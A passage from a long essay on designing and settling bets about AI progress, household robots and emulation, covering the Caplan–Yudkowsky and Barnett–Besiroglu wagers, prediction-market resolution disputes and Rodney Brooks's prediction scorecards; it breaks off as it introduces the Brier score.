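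The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't have to be repaid either if the world ended. Caplan more or less agreed. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and he regarded the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that.

This makes the implied chance of doom surprisingly slippery. If Yudkowsky can earn or borrow at a real interest rate r, he breaks even when the chance of doom is

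p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

The implied probability of doom is 50% at a rate of zero, 35% at 2%, 17% at 4%, and about zero at 5.5%. The same $100 and $200 could therefore suit someone who thinks doom has a 50% chance or someone who thinks it is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky's reasons for betting make the odds even less informative. In 2016 he lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on a computer's Go match against a human champion and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world, hoping that Caplan would win again. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief about the timing.

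Advance payment puts all the risk of default on the doubter. If Caplan thought doom was impossible and could earn 2% elsewhere, he would still need a 65% chance of repayment to break even. One commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it in 2030. Another argued that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his beliefs about AI, which seems right, since a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save. The lender could ask for security, but a borrower who must set aside $200 to receive $100 has less to spend, which defeats the purpose of paying in advance.

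A reader suggested advance payment for the 2022 offer too. At the same stakes, Barnett and Besiroglu would have given Helm-Burger $500 in 2022, and he would have owed them $2,000 in 2030 if they won. Moving the payment date without changing the amount also changes the odds. With a 7% return on the $500, his break-even chance of winning falls from 75% to about 57%. To keep it at 75%, the repayment would have to rise to about $3,440.

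Bets on emulation often have no deadline, which makes them poorly suited to advance payment. One commenter on Caplan's post paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives. But $10 in a fund earning 5% a year after inflation would also grow to $1,000 in about 94 years, and the bet might take longer to pay out. A similar contract on emulation would need a date by which the debt falls due.

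### Settling a little every two years

In *Tamay's Shortform*, Besiroglu (posting as Tamay, 2022) proposed a way to settle bets on distant questions before the answer is known. After five years, both bettors would report their current odds to a trusted intermediary, who would announce the two reports together. Either bettor could then leave the bet, and the payment would depend on how far the average of the two reports had moved from the original odds. In the 2022 offer, Besiroglu and Barnett shortened the interval to two years and made the procedure optional.

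Suppose an optimist and a sceptic each stake $500 at even odds on a household robot by 2040. Two years later the optimist reports a probability of 80% and the sceptic 40%. The average, 60%, is ten points above the original 50%. On the simplest reading of Besiroglu's rule, the sceptic pays the optimist a tenth of the $1,000 pot, or $100.

The optimist could double that by reporting 100%, which would raise the average to 70%. To discourage this, each bettor must accept further bets at the odds they report. An optimist who believes 80% but must bet at 100% expects to lose 0.2F on a further bet with a pot of F. Lying earns an extra $100, so F must exceed $500, half the original pot, for honesty to be more profitable. Besiroglu asked for further bets that were a "non-trivial" fraction of the existing ones, which may be too small. In a reply, he also accepted that bettors might have to take either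 side at their reported odds, and that someone who could offset the risk with bets elsewhere might still get away with lying.

A commenter pointed out that money can change hands even if nobody has learned anything. If the optimist believed 90% and the sceptic 45% from the start, their average was already 67.5% when they bet at 50%. If neither had changed their mind two years later, the sceptic would owe $175. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets more favourable odds expects to earn more in any bet. That is true, but in an ordinary bet an event decides who gets paid, whereas here the payment may only reflect who negotiated better.

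Another commenter doubted that the bettors would get closer to the truth about something neither could test, and preferred to find nearer events on which they disagree. For emulation, they could bet on whether a mouse connectome will be completed by a certain date. A nearer bet is usually better if the bettors can find one. But a sceptic might expect the connectome on time and still think a working emulation is a century away, which would leave the two with only the distant question to bet on.

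### Letting a foundation hold the stakes

Long Bets, a website that the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, reduces the risk of default by collecting both stakes in advance. According to a 2017 review by the independent researcher Gwern, a predictor paid $50 to publish a prediction, and a challenger could then bet against it at even odds. Each side had to stake at least $200, and the bet had to run for at least two years. The winnings had to go to charity, which kept the site legal in the United States.

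The foundation invested the stakes cautiously and kept half of the growth. Gwern guessed that the stakes earned 3% a year at best, compared with about 7% from shares. After t years the winner's charity would get 2 × 1.03ᵗ for each dollar that the winner had staked, while a dollar in shares would have grown to 1.07ᵗ. The bet is therefore worth making only if the chance of winning is

p > ½ × (1.07 / 1.03)ᵗ

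For a bet to do as much for charity as investing the money and donating it later, the bettor needs a 54% chance of winning if it lasts two years, 73% if it lasts ten and 99% if it lasts 18. Beyond 18 years, even someone certain to win would do more for charity by investing. If the stakes earned nothing, the limit would be just over ten years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor passed that limit long ago. When the site launched, they each bet $10,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. By Gwern's figures, the winner's charity will get about $44,000 after 27 years. If the winner had invested the same $10,000 in shares, it would have grown to about $62,000.

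Gwern also found that hardly anyone used the site, which had 29 registered bets after 15 years. He identified about 41 open predictions that he expected to profit from betting against, but few or none of the predictors accepted his bets. He blamed the low returns, the lack of publicity and the fixed odds, and recommended closing the site. Fixed odds are a serious obstacle for emulation bets, because someone who gives ems a 3% chance of beating other AI won't bet on them at even odds but might stake $100 against $9,900.

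Investing the stakes differently can fix the low return. Warren Buffett used Long Bets for his wager with Ted Seides that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds, but he didn't let the foundation hold the money. The stakes went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's company. In early December 2026 a ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.08%. If a foundation earned that and passed all of it on, the break-even chance for a ten-year bet would fall from 73% to about 60%. That threshold is reasonable for strangers who want certainty of payment, but probably too high for people who trust each other.

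### The 2026 growth bet

The parties to the August 2026 growth bet agreed on its main terms on X within two days. The resulting *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* is more complete than any of the earlier contracts:

- Parties. It consists of three separate bets at 4:1. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.
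- Data source. The parties use the US Bureau of Economic Analysis series for real output per person. MacAskill's side wins if any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarter recorded a year or more earlier.
- Revisions. The bet settles as soon as a release shows such a quarter. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet.
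- Arbiter. The arbiter, whom the parties have yet to choose, would also settle the bet if the bureau abandons the series.
- Payment. The amounts rise with consumer prices. Everyone receives cash except MacAskill, who would choose a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks for Moll to pay.

The separate bets make it clear who owes whom. If Ho failed to pay, Albanie and Cohen would lose their winnings, but MacAskill's claim on Moll would be unaffected. The separate bets also show that five-sixths of the $240,000 depends on Ho paying.

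The rule on revisions slightly favours MacAskill's side. They would win for good with one early reading of 15.6%, even if the bureau later cut it to 14%. They could also win if a 2030 figure was too low at first but the bureau revised it upward in 2032.

For a bet on an economic explosion, tying the payment to consumer prices works less well than tying it to a share index. Adjusting for consumer prices preserves what the winnings can buy, but people who have become much richer care less about the same purchases. If a dollar of purchasing power would be worth half as much to MacAskill's side after such growth, its break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine. The stakes suggest it is, but they don't show that 20% is anyone's forecast.

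Much of this would work for a wager on a robot or an emulation, but the parts that rely on the bureau to measure the outcome would not.

| Device | For a robot bet | For an emulation bet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bets between named people | works unchanged | works, with heirs added |
| Settlement as soon as the event happens | works unchanged | works unchanged |
| Stakes linked to consumer prices | adequate for a few years | a share index is better |
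| No money set aside | adequate among people who know each other | weak, because the bettors may die first |
| Official data series | needs an agreed test and someone to run it | needs an agreed test and someone to run it |
| Third estimate for close results | more test runs | a repeat by another laboratory |
| Arbiter chosen later | better chosen at the start | an institution, with a rule for replacing it |

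Linking stakes to consumer prices also relies on an official statistic, but only to set the amount paid. That statistic is easier to replace than a missing robot test. Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed to choose another index, or ask a third party, if the government dropped or distorted the official one.

The rule for close results needs some care when applied to robots rather than economic data. Suppose the parties require 299 dishwasher runs without a failure, but let a robot that fails once continue to 473 runs and pass if it doesn't fail again. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing either test alone, 299 runs with no failures or 473 with at most one. With the second chance, it passes about 7.6% of the time. The parties can accept that or require more runs, as long as they decide before testing starts.

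## Deciding who won

Barnett and Besiroglu conceded the 2022 bet years before the later deadline, so nobody had to test a dishwashing robot to settle it. Under the terms, they would lose if AI met two of their seven conditions. When Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, it wasn't clear that AI had met even one.

AI was closest to meeting the condition on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI had just announced GPT-4, which averaged 86.4%, and one reader thought the condition was almost certainly met. But the contract required more than 80% in every subject, and GPT-4 could have averaged 86.4% by scoring 87% in 56 subjects and 53% in the last one. On MATH, the contract required 90%, and Google's Minerva model had scored a little over 50%. A third condition required a single training run costing $1 billion. When a reader pointed to a British government plan to spend £900 million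 on a supercomputer, Barnett replied that the contract counted the cost of the run, not the cost of the machine.

Barnett therefore conceded before he thought he had lost. He wrote that he very probably would lose, and that a win would probably rest on a technicality. He had also told readers that he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". He left Besiroglu free to carry on, and Besiroglu did so until December 23.

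The pair owed $500 to Tomás B. and $500 to Helm-Burger, whose bet had more than six years left when Barnett conceded. One of the winners confirmed that both men had paid and promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, but kept the option of returning it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor".

With a 10% chance of winning the 2026 bet, the pair could expect to lose 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $500 = $400 by waiting, so conceding early and paying $500 cost them only $100 more. Besiroglu, as Tamay, had proposed a procedure for leaving a bet early that would have cost them a little less. If Barnett had put the pair's chances at 10% and Tomás B. had put them at 5%, the average of 7.5% would have been 42.5 points below the original 50%, and the pair would have paid $425.

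By September 2024, Manifold traders were still betting on the original terms and gave the pair a 1.9% chance of winning in the 2030 version of *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Three years after the offer, a reader looked back and found that the benchmark and mathematics conditions had all been met, while the dishwashing robot and Tesla's self-driving car had not arrived. If the reader is right about any two of the benchmarks, the pair would also have lost under the written terms.

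One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against, that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett disagreed, and he was right to, because losing the bet showed only that AI had become good at certain tests, even though a win would have counted against the claim. He had already changed his views substantially, however, as he reported in *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he considered the mid-2030s the most likely time. The median was much later than that because he allowed for delays such as regulation and war.

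### Where Barnett thought he went wrong

In his retrospective on the seven conditions, Barnett found several different mistakes.

He hadn't extended the existing trends for MMLU and training cost. The computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, so it would double seven times, a 128-fold increase, in the three and a half years that remained. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, the contract's fallback rate, the cost of the largest run would still grow about 37-fold. At that rate, a run that cost $27 million in mid-2022 would be followed by one that cost $1 billion by the deadline.

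He had relied on the reputations of the mathematics and programming tests. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had made the test look very hard, but it came from a small, old model, GPT-2. A DeepMind paper had shown that a program could pass every check on APPS, the set of programming problems, without being correct. He also suspected he had overestimated the difficulty of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because Paul Christiano, a researcher and former contestant, may have exaggerated it.

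He was too hard on himself in places. He thought 80% on MMLU wouldn't show much competence, since guessing alone scores 25%, but another reader pointed out that average human raters scored only about 35% and experts about 90%.

The Tesla condition also held up better than Barnett expected. It required fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, which he decided was a low bar because most people drive further than that in a lifetime. Yet on December 31, 2025, the day before the deadline, Stumpf (2025) reported in *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close* that more and more of the company's promises about autonomous cars had failed to materialise. The condition also required Tesla to publish its error rate, including errors that human drivers had prevented, so the company could keep it unmet by publishing nothing.

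Barnett still suspected that he and Besiroglu were "fundamentally right" about the dishwashing robot.

### Losing without a robot

There are 21 ways to choose two of the seven conditions, and 15 of them leave out the robot, so the pair could lose even if no one builds a robot that can hold a plate.

A simple model shows how little such a loss reveals about robots. Suppose that each of the five conditions on software and training cost has an independent 50% chance, and ignore Tesla. The chance that at least two of the five happen is 26/32, or 81%. If the robot were certain to arrive, one of the five would be enough, and the pair's chance of losing would rise only to 31/32, or 97%. Somebody who gave the robot a 10% chance beforehand, and then learned only that the pair had lost, should raise that to

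(0.1 × 31/32) / (0.1 × 31/32 + 0.9 × 26/32) ≈ 11.7%

A win would have been more informative, lowering the same 10% to under 2%, because the pair could win only if almost nothing on the list happened.

The conditions weren't really independent. One reader thought they would tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on general progress in AI. The writer whose retracted post prompted the offer doubted this for physical tasks. He or she thought driving and handling objects require excellent models of the visual world and solutions to control problems that have little to do with writing software. The results so far fit the writer's view better, as AI has passed the tests but has not managed the two physical tasks.

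Separate bets would have kept this information. Barnett and Besiroglu could have bet about $70 on each condition, with different odds for each. They would probably have lost most of these bets but won the one on dishes. A reader suggested a separate Metaculus question for each task. Tomás B. offered to replace MATH with something harder, but Barnett declined because he didn't want to be careless again.

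### Whether any robot met the clause in time

No public evidence had met the dishwashing clause by January 1, 2026. The robotics company Figure came closest. Its *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, from September 2025, presents a robot loading racks that leave only about a centimetre of room for error. The clause also requires the robot to unload the machine and stack the dishes in a cabinet. A month later, Time (2025) reported that the newer Figure 03 could load a dishwasher, but that a human had to start the wash and help if the robot dropped something.

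1X's NEO still needed human help. In November, Crowe wrote in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that he had yet to see a humanoid complete a household chore. Crowe edits robotics coverage, so he had probably seen most of the humanoid videos.

Figure released a film of the full sequence on January 27, 26 days too late. In it, a robot running the company's Helix 02 model unloads a dishwasher, puts the items into cabinets, reloads the machine and starts it. OODA Loop's *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* counts 61 actions. Futurism quotes a company statement that the run took four minutes with "no resets and no human intervention".

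An earlier release wouldn't have changed the result, because the clause excludes any video without a malfunction rate. The date would have mattered if Figure had completed 299 clean runs in December and published them in January. The 2022 offer requires the event to occur by the deadline, but its dishwashing clause also requires a public demonstration, and Barnett and Besiroglu didn't specify when the demonstration had to become public.

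Traders disputed this point in 2026, with much more money at stake. On Polymarket, a site where people trade on events using cryptocurrency, a contract asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on June 1. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), Polymarket advised that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify, while the traders who had bet on a sale argued that only the date of the sale mattered. Either rule would work for a robot bet. Requiring publication by the deadline is simpler, but it gives a company that knows about the bet a reason to hold back or rush out a film.

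### The parties or an arbiter

The easiest way to settle a bet is for the loser to concede, as Barnett did. This works badly when the loser doesn't want to pay, and it can leave a bet only partly settled when partners disagree about whether they have lost. For nine months, only half of the 2022 team had conceded.

An arbiter can decide when the parties can't. In a bet on AGI by 2030, Daniel Kokotajlo received $1,000 at the start and will owe $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if AGI hasn't arrived. The two sides named Ramana Kumar as arbiter and asked him to judge whether there is "convincing evidence" of a working AGI on 6/7/2030. They gave him a list of guidelines but left the final standard to him. Naming a person both sides trust is sensible for something so hard to define. But it means that they are betting on Kumar's opinion, which may change in the meantime, and he may be unavailable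 when they need him. (The date is also June 7 to an American and July 6 to most Europeans.)

The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* put off choosing their arbiter. That saves effort if no dispute arises. If one does, each side will know by then which candidates are likely to agree with it, so choosing an arbiter may be as hard as settling the dispute.

### The developer's word

Under the dishwashing clause, disputes go to the first author of the demonstration. Some money contracts on Tesla's Optimus robot also rely on Tesla to verify the outcome. The rules of Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* require the outcome to be "verified from Tesla" and bar Tesla's employees from trading. The bar removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Tesla still has a commercial reason to announce a sale.

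A developer may also be able to satisfy the wording without finishing the product. Struct's *Will Tesla release Optimus by June 30, 2026?* gives Polymarket's rules for a similar contract, under which a paid preorder counts as a release. Tesla could have settled that contract by opening a checkout page before it shipped any robots.

Solflare's contract is also unclear about which robots and dates count. It covers "the Tesla Optimus (or another humanoid robot)" on sale to the public before December 31, 2026. 1X may already have met the literal terms by selling NEO, yet traders gave the contract only a 20% chance, presumably because they assumed that the other robot must also come from Tesla. The heading is "Before 2027", which would include a sale on December 31, but the rules would exclude it.

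### A platform's staff or the question's creator

Manifold staff will resolve the 2026 version of *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. They have less reason to favour one side than a bettor does. But the question includes only the short list of seven conditions and links to the detailed definitions. A staff member who didn't follow the link would have to decide what "reliably" means for a dishwashing robot without seeing the 1% limit in those definitions.

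On most Manifold questions, the creator decides the outcome and may also be trading on it. One such question, about Tesla's robotaxis, led to a long dispute. Like the household robot NEO, robotaxis raise the difficulty of how much human help a robot may have. *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) required cars that drive themselves within a limited area without human supervision. The creator had ruled out a backup driver in the driver's seat. Tesla then launched with the driver's seat empty and a safety monitor in the passenger seat, which nobody had foreseen.

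The creator tentatively ruled that a monitor disqualified the car only if that person had to watch the road and be ready to stop it in an emergency. A monitor could still have a button to request that the car pull over safely. He also wanted to know whether the cars would have crashed without a monitor, which is the right question but very hard to answer. By his figures, human drivers have a non-fatal crash about every 500,000 miles. A clean record over 100,000 miles is therefore weak evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver, since a car exactly that safe has an 82% chance of achieving one and a car that crashes three times as often still has a 55% chance.

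As evidence came in, the creator kept adding to the rules. In November 2025, more than two months after the deadline, he proposed that miles driven with an empty driver's seat must grow roughly exponentially over the following year. In February 2026 he made explicit that the cars had to be at least as safe as human drivers. Both are reasonable requirements for a real robotaxi service, but traders had bought their shares before he added them. The question was still open in May 2026, when Manifold traders gave it a 9% chance of resolving yes.

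He did include one safeguard that other contracts should copy. If monitors were still present after a year, or Tesla hadn't been open about remote control by June 22, 2026, he would presume the answer was no. Without this default, a company could keep a question open forever by releasing no data.

A simpler question about the same cars closed quickly. Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* required at least 10,000 rides with no human available as a backup, and resolved to no on January 19, 2026. It leaves out much of what the longer question was meant to measure, but a bettor who mainly wants an answer may prefer it.

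### Discretion clauses and token votes

Some exchanges reserve the right to choose a payout when their rules don't cover what happened. Kalshi, a US exchange for trading on events, used such a clause after the February 2026 Super Bowl. Traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million in a market on who would perform at halftime. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background, without a microphone.

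Steptoe's *It's Not On The House* (2026) explains that Kalshi had defined the key term to exclude people who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument. It was unclear whether she had sung. A contract on household robots can have the same problem even if it defines autonomy perfectly, because a video may not show whether the robot or a remote operator was moving the arms.

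Kalshi paid each side the last price before it paused trading, $0.74 for a "no" share and $0.26 for a "yes". The two add up to a dollar, so traders as a group got all their money back, but someone who had paid $0.90 for a "no" lost $0.16, and someone who had paid $0.10 for a "yes" gained $0.16. Kalshi never decided which of them was right. Polymarket had a similar contract and ruled that she had performed. Fortune (2026) reports that one Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator and sought $3,700.

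Steptoe, a law firm, advises exchanges to limit their discretion, name their sources of evidence and test the wording against odd cases before trading starts. That is good advice for private bettors too. Refunding what each trader paid would have been fairer than settling the market at the last price, which partly reflected guesses about how Kalshi would rule.

If traders challenge a proposed outcome on Polymarket twice, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide it by vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised by The Defiant, found that the ten largest holders cast over half the votes in most disputes. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in roughly the first five months of 2026.

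Traders bet $7.2 million on whether Tesla would launch a driverless robotaxi service before July 2025, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*. Tesla launched one in June with about a dozen cars, but only for people it had invited, and the contract's rules excluded a service restricted to "invite-only testers".

The losing side challenged the "no" twice. Landymore, in *Tesla Bros Are Begging Polymarket to Change the Rules*, quotes a holder of 825,000 "yes" shares who appealed to set theory and argued that the passengers were invited users, not invited testers. Even if one accepts that distinction, the argument fails because the wording that Gizmodo quotes also required that a member of the general public be able to summon a car. The head of a company can influence the betting as well as the event, and Elon Musk had earlier called the contract a "money-making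 opportunity".

If the service had opened to everyone, the dispute might have shifted to whether the rules allowed a human monitor. One part of the rules barred a human from "actively controlling" the car, and another barred anyone "positioned to take control". A monitor with a stop button fits the second description but not the first.

### A procedure for a judge

A judge of a robot or emulation bet could avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order.

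1. Fix the wording. Start from the text as it stood when the parties agreed, and add later clarifications only if both sides accepted them. Interpret unclear phrases before looking at the evidence. In the dishwashing clause, the judge would decide at this point that "wash" means loading and running the machine.
2. List the evidence from before the deadline. Record separately when the event happened and when somebody published it. The grader of 32 AI milestones in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found it "hard and subjective" to work out exactly when AI first achieved something. A judge has an easier job, and needs to know only whether it happened in time.
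3. Check each condition separately, and mark it met, unmet or doubtful. The dishwashing clause requires every one of its conditions, so a single clear failure decides it. Figure's films had no malfunction rate, and the judge needn't argue about whether a human who presses the start button counts as help.
4. Work out whether the doubts matter. In the 2022 bet, let m be the number of conditions met and d the number in doubt. Barnett and Besiroglu lose if m is at least 2 and win if m + d is at most 1. Only between those cases does the judge have to resolve a doubt. On the day Barnett conceded, m was arguably 0 and d was 1, so he would have won if the deadline had been that day.
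5. Decide or void. If a doubt still controls the result, apply the contract's default. If it has none, allow a fixed period for new evidence about what happened before the deadline, then cancel the bet and return each side's own stake. Publish the reasons and the list of doubtful conditions either way, so that anyone who scores the bettors' records later can tell a clear loss from a technical one.

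## Scoring a long list of dated predictions

Most people who bet on robots or emulation leave too short a record to score, but Rodney Brooks is an exception. His 2018 list has three tables of predictions, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He has reviewed them every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

Some entries have two or three dates, so the tables contain 53 separate claims. Of these, 36 are "no earlier than" (NET) dates, ten are "by" dates, six are "not in my lifetime" and one is a bare year. The 42 NET and "not in my lifetime" claims can fail only if the predicted event happens too soon.

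Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. Electric cars needed few new parts, while almost all of the technology for the hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at high speed, still had to be developed. He assumed that a technology no lab had demonstrated was a very long way off, that one at the prototype stage was still a long way off, and that only one already in wide use might spread soon.

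In his first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), he explained how he would color the dates. Green means he was right, red means he was too pessimistic, and blue means he was too optimistic, because a deadline passed without the predicted event. He reserved a paler blue for no-earlier-than dates that were right but later looked far too early.

One date in Brooks's list has changed, although he says he leaves the predictions as he wrote them and only adds comments alongside. In 2018 he dated a first driverless taxi service with fixed stops "NET 2022", and *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) gives the same date. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) gives "NET 2021". This was probably a copying error, and it didn't affect his verdict, because he thinks no such service existed in either year. But it made the prediction slightly easier to get right, and nobody else was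 keeping the official copy. One reader in a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), argued that a credible scorecard belongs on a third-party platform such as Metaculus.

### The robot entries

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Status after summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that gets around almost any US home: lab demonstration | NET 2026 | right |
| The same robot as an expensive product | NET 2030 | open |
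| The same robot as an affordable product | NET 2035 | open |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | right, called early |
| Robot that carries a parcel the last ten yards, from vehicle to inside the front door: lab demonstration | NET 2025 | right |
| The same delivery robot in use | NET 2028 | right, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 "(I hope!)" | open |

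Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". Suction grippers had become much better at picking items from a jumbled pile, but hands with fingers had improved very slowly. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum could find their way around a house but couldn't climb a single step. A few labs had shown robots helping elderly people with one task, but none had shown a general helper. He had seen no robot deliver a parcel from the street, and he doubted that anyone would deploy one this decade.

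Brooks's verdict on home navigation depends on a condition he added later. Small four-legged robots can climb stairs, but he doesn't count them as home robots because they are unsafe around children and can only scramble about. The 2018 entry requires only a robot that can get around the home, so a strict judge might decide that one of these machines had already met it, which would make "NET 2026" too pessimistic. The original wording gives Brooks a better defense because it mentions clutter and narrow pathways, and he notes elsewhere that four-legged robots are wider than people, slip a lot and can't open unfamiliar doors.

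A film released in 2019 by a carmaker and a robot company does not fulfill the delivery prediction, which requires the robot to put the package inside. In the film, a humanoid climbs out of a van and takes a package up three steps to a front stoop. Brooks calls it theater, but the delivery would not count even if the robot did everything by itself, because the package stayed outside the door.

In summer 2026 Brooks dropped the long tables from future reviews and marked seven more claims before their dates arrived, including both 2028 robot entries in the table above. Nineteen claims remain open, and only two of them have "by" dates.

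Six of the seven predictions he scored early were no-earlier-than dates, so he was judging that none of those events would happen in the next 6 to 18 months. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, was on course for ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have had to add 40 more in 2027. He is very probably right about all six, but an independent scorer should wait for the dates to pass, because closing the predictions early gains nothing.

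### When a human is helping

Brooks's most disputed verdict is on a prediction about taxis, but the same problem will arise with household robots. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024, eight years before the earliest date he had predicted, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this".

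Instead of marking the prediction wrong, Brooks introduced a category in January 2025 called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted one but rely on human help that the company doesn't advertise. For example, when a Waymo car gets stuck, a remote worker can tell it to go around a parked truck or ignore a dead traffic light. Other people earn about $20 through an app for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

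There is a good case for the rule. According to the 2018 post, the milestones were about sustainable businesses rather than demonstrations, and a driverless taxi saves less money if the company must pay people to watch it. Waymo's cars also depend on people in practice. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections.

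Outsiders can't easily measure this help. For *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven companies about it, including how often humans step in, and reported a "stunning lack of transparency". Waymo declined to give the number of requests per mile and called it "not material", according to The Verge.

Brooks's rule against remote human help predates Waymo's success in San Francisco, so he didn't invent it to avoid counting that success. In January 2019 he wrote that a driverless car has no human driver in it or "even operating it remotely". In January 2021 he refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, because it had remote overseers. But both statements came after the 2018 post, which doesn't mention remote help.

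The case against the rule starts with how little help there seems to be. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy people around the clock amount to 11,760 working hours a week, so each hour of assistance supported about

4,000,000 / 11,760 ≈ 340 miles

In January 2025 Brooks cited reports that humans stepped in every one to two miles. At that rate, each assistant in 2026 would have had to answer a request every 11 to 21 seconds. That might be possible if most requests needed one click, but nobody could drive a car that way. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) also reports that Waymo told Congress its remote staff had never driven its taxis on US roads. The same figures imply about 34 rides per hour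 of assistance, far more than a taxi driver could manage, although they leave out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars.

In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion started by calvinfo, one reader accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in California in 2024. Disengagements are not the same as requests for remote advice, so that figure doesn't settle the matter. A year earlier, another reader had made a stronger objection, that the bar was so vague that Brooks might reject Waymo even if humans stepped in only once every 1,000 miles. Brooks has never said how much human help he would allow, so he can maintain that his prediction holds as long as Waymo uses any remote staff.

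Brooks has also used two definitions at once. When he called the 50-city prediction early, he counted services with remote operators, as long as nobody sat in the front seats. This was generous, since it made the event he had predicted against easier to achieve, but he would win anyway. If he applied the same definition to the 2032 entry, Waymo's San Francisco service could count, and his prediction would have been eight years too pessimistic.

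The word "arbitrary" in the 2032 entry gives Brooks a better argument. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely stops right at his house. His 2018 comment beside the entry used what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do as the standard. A judge could mark the prediction as still standing for that reason alone, without deciding how many remote workers are too many. The prediction would probably fail once Waymo's cars could stop right at the passenger's door.

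### Right and still too optimistic

A no-earlier-than date is safest when it is early. Let F(t) be the chance that something happens before year t. A claim that it will happen no earlier than t is right with probability

1 − F(t)

which can only fall as t gets later. Suppose that in 2018 a robot helper for the elderly had a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hadn't already arrived. "NET 2019" would have had a 95% chance of being right, "NET 2028" about 60%, and "NET 2048" only 21%. Anyone can build a perfect record by predicting that difficult things won't happen next year. Brooks took more risk than that, especially with "NET 2048" for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

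This explains how he can be right about most of his dates and still call himself too optimistic. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some people told him at the time that he was far too gloomy. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. His prediction was right, but a prediction of "no earlier than 2032" might have been right too. He now calls his date "probably wildly optimistic".

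Brooks seems to read his own dates as rough guesses of when things will arrive, as well as limits on how early they could. In summer 2026 he wrote that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because no lab had shown that a robot could do what he had predicted. Slow progress makes a no-earlier-than date more likely to hold, so it endangers these dates only as guesses of when the robots will arrive.

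Brooks uses a paler blue to try to deal with this. In January 2022 he used it for a prediction that no US freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He had been right, but only because nobody was trying to build one, and he asked whether he deserved credit. He deserves a little, since he was not wrong, but the result isn't evidence of how well he judged the technology. A more useful scorecard would show, beside each green date, how many years have passed since then without the event and whether anyone was working on it.

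### Four robot entries under the Brier score

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts that come with probabilities. For N predictions it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

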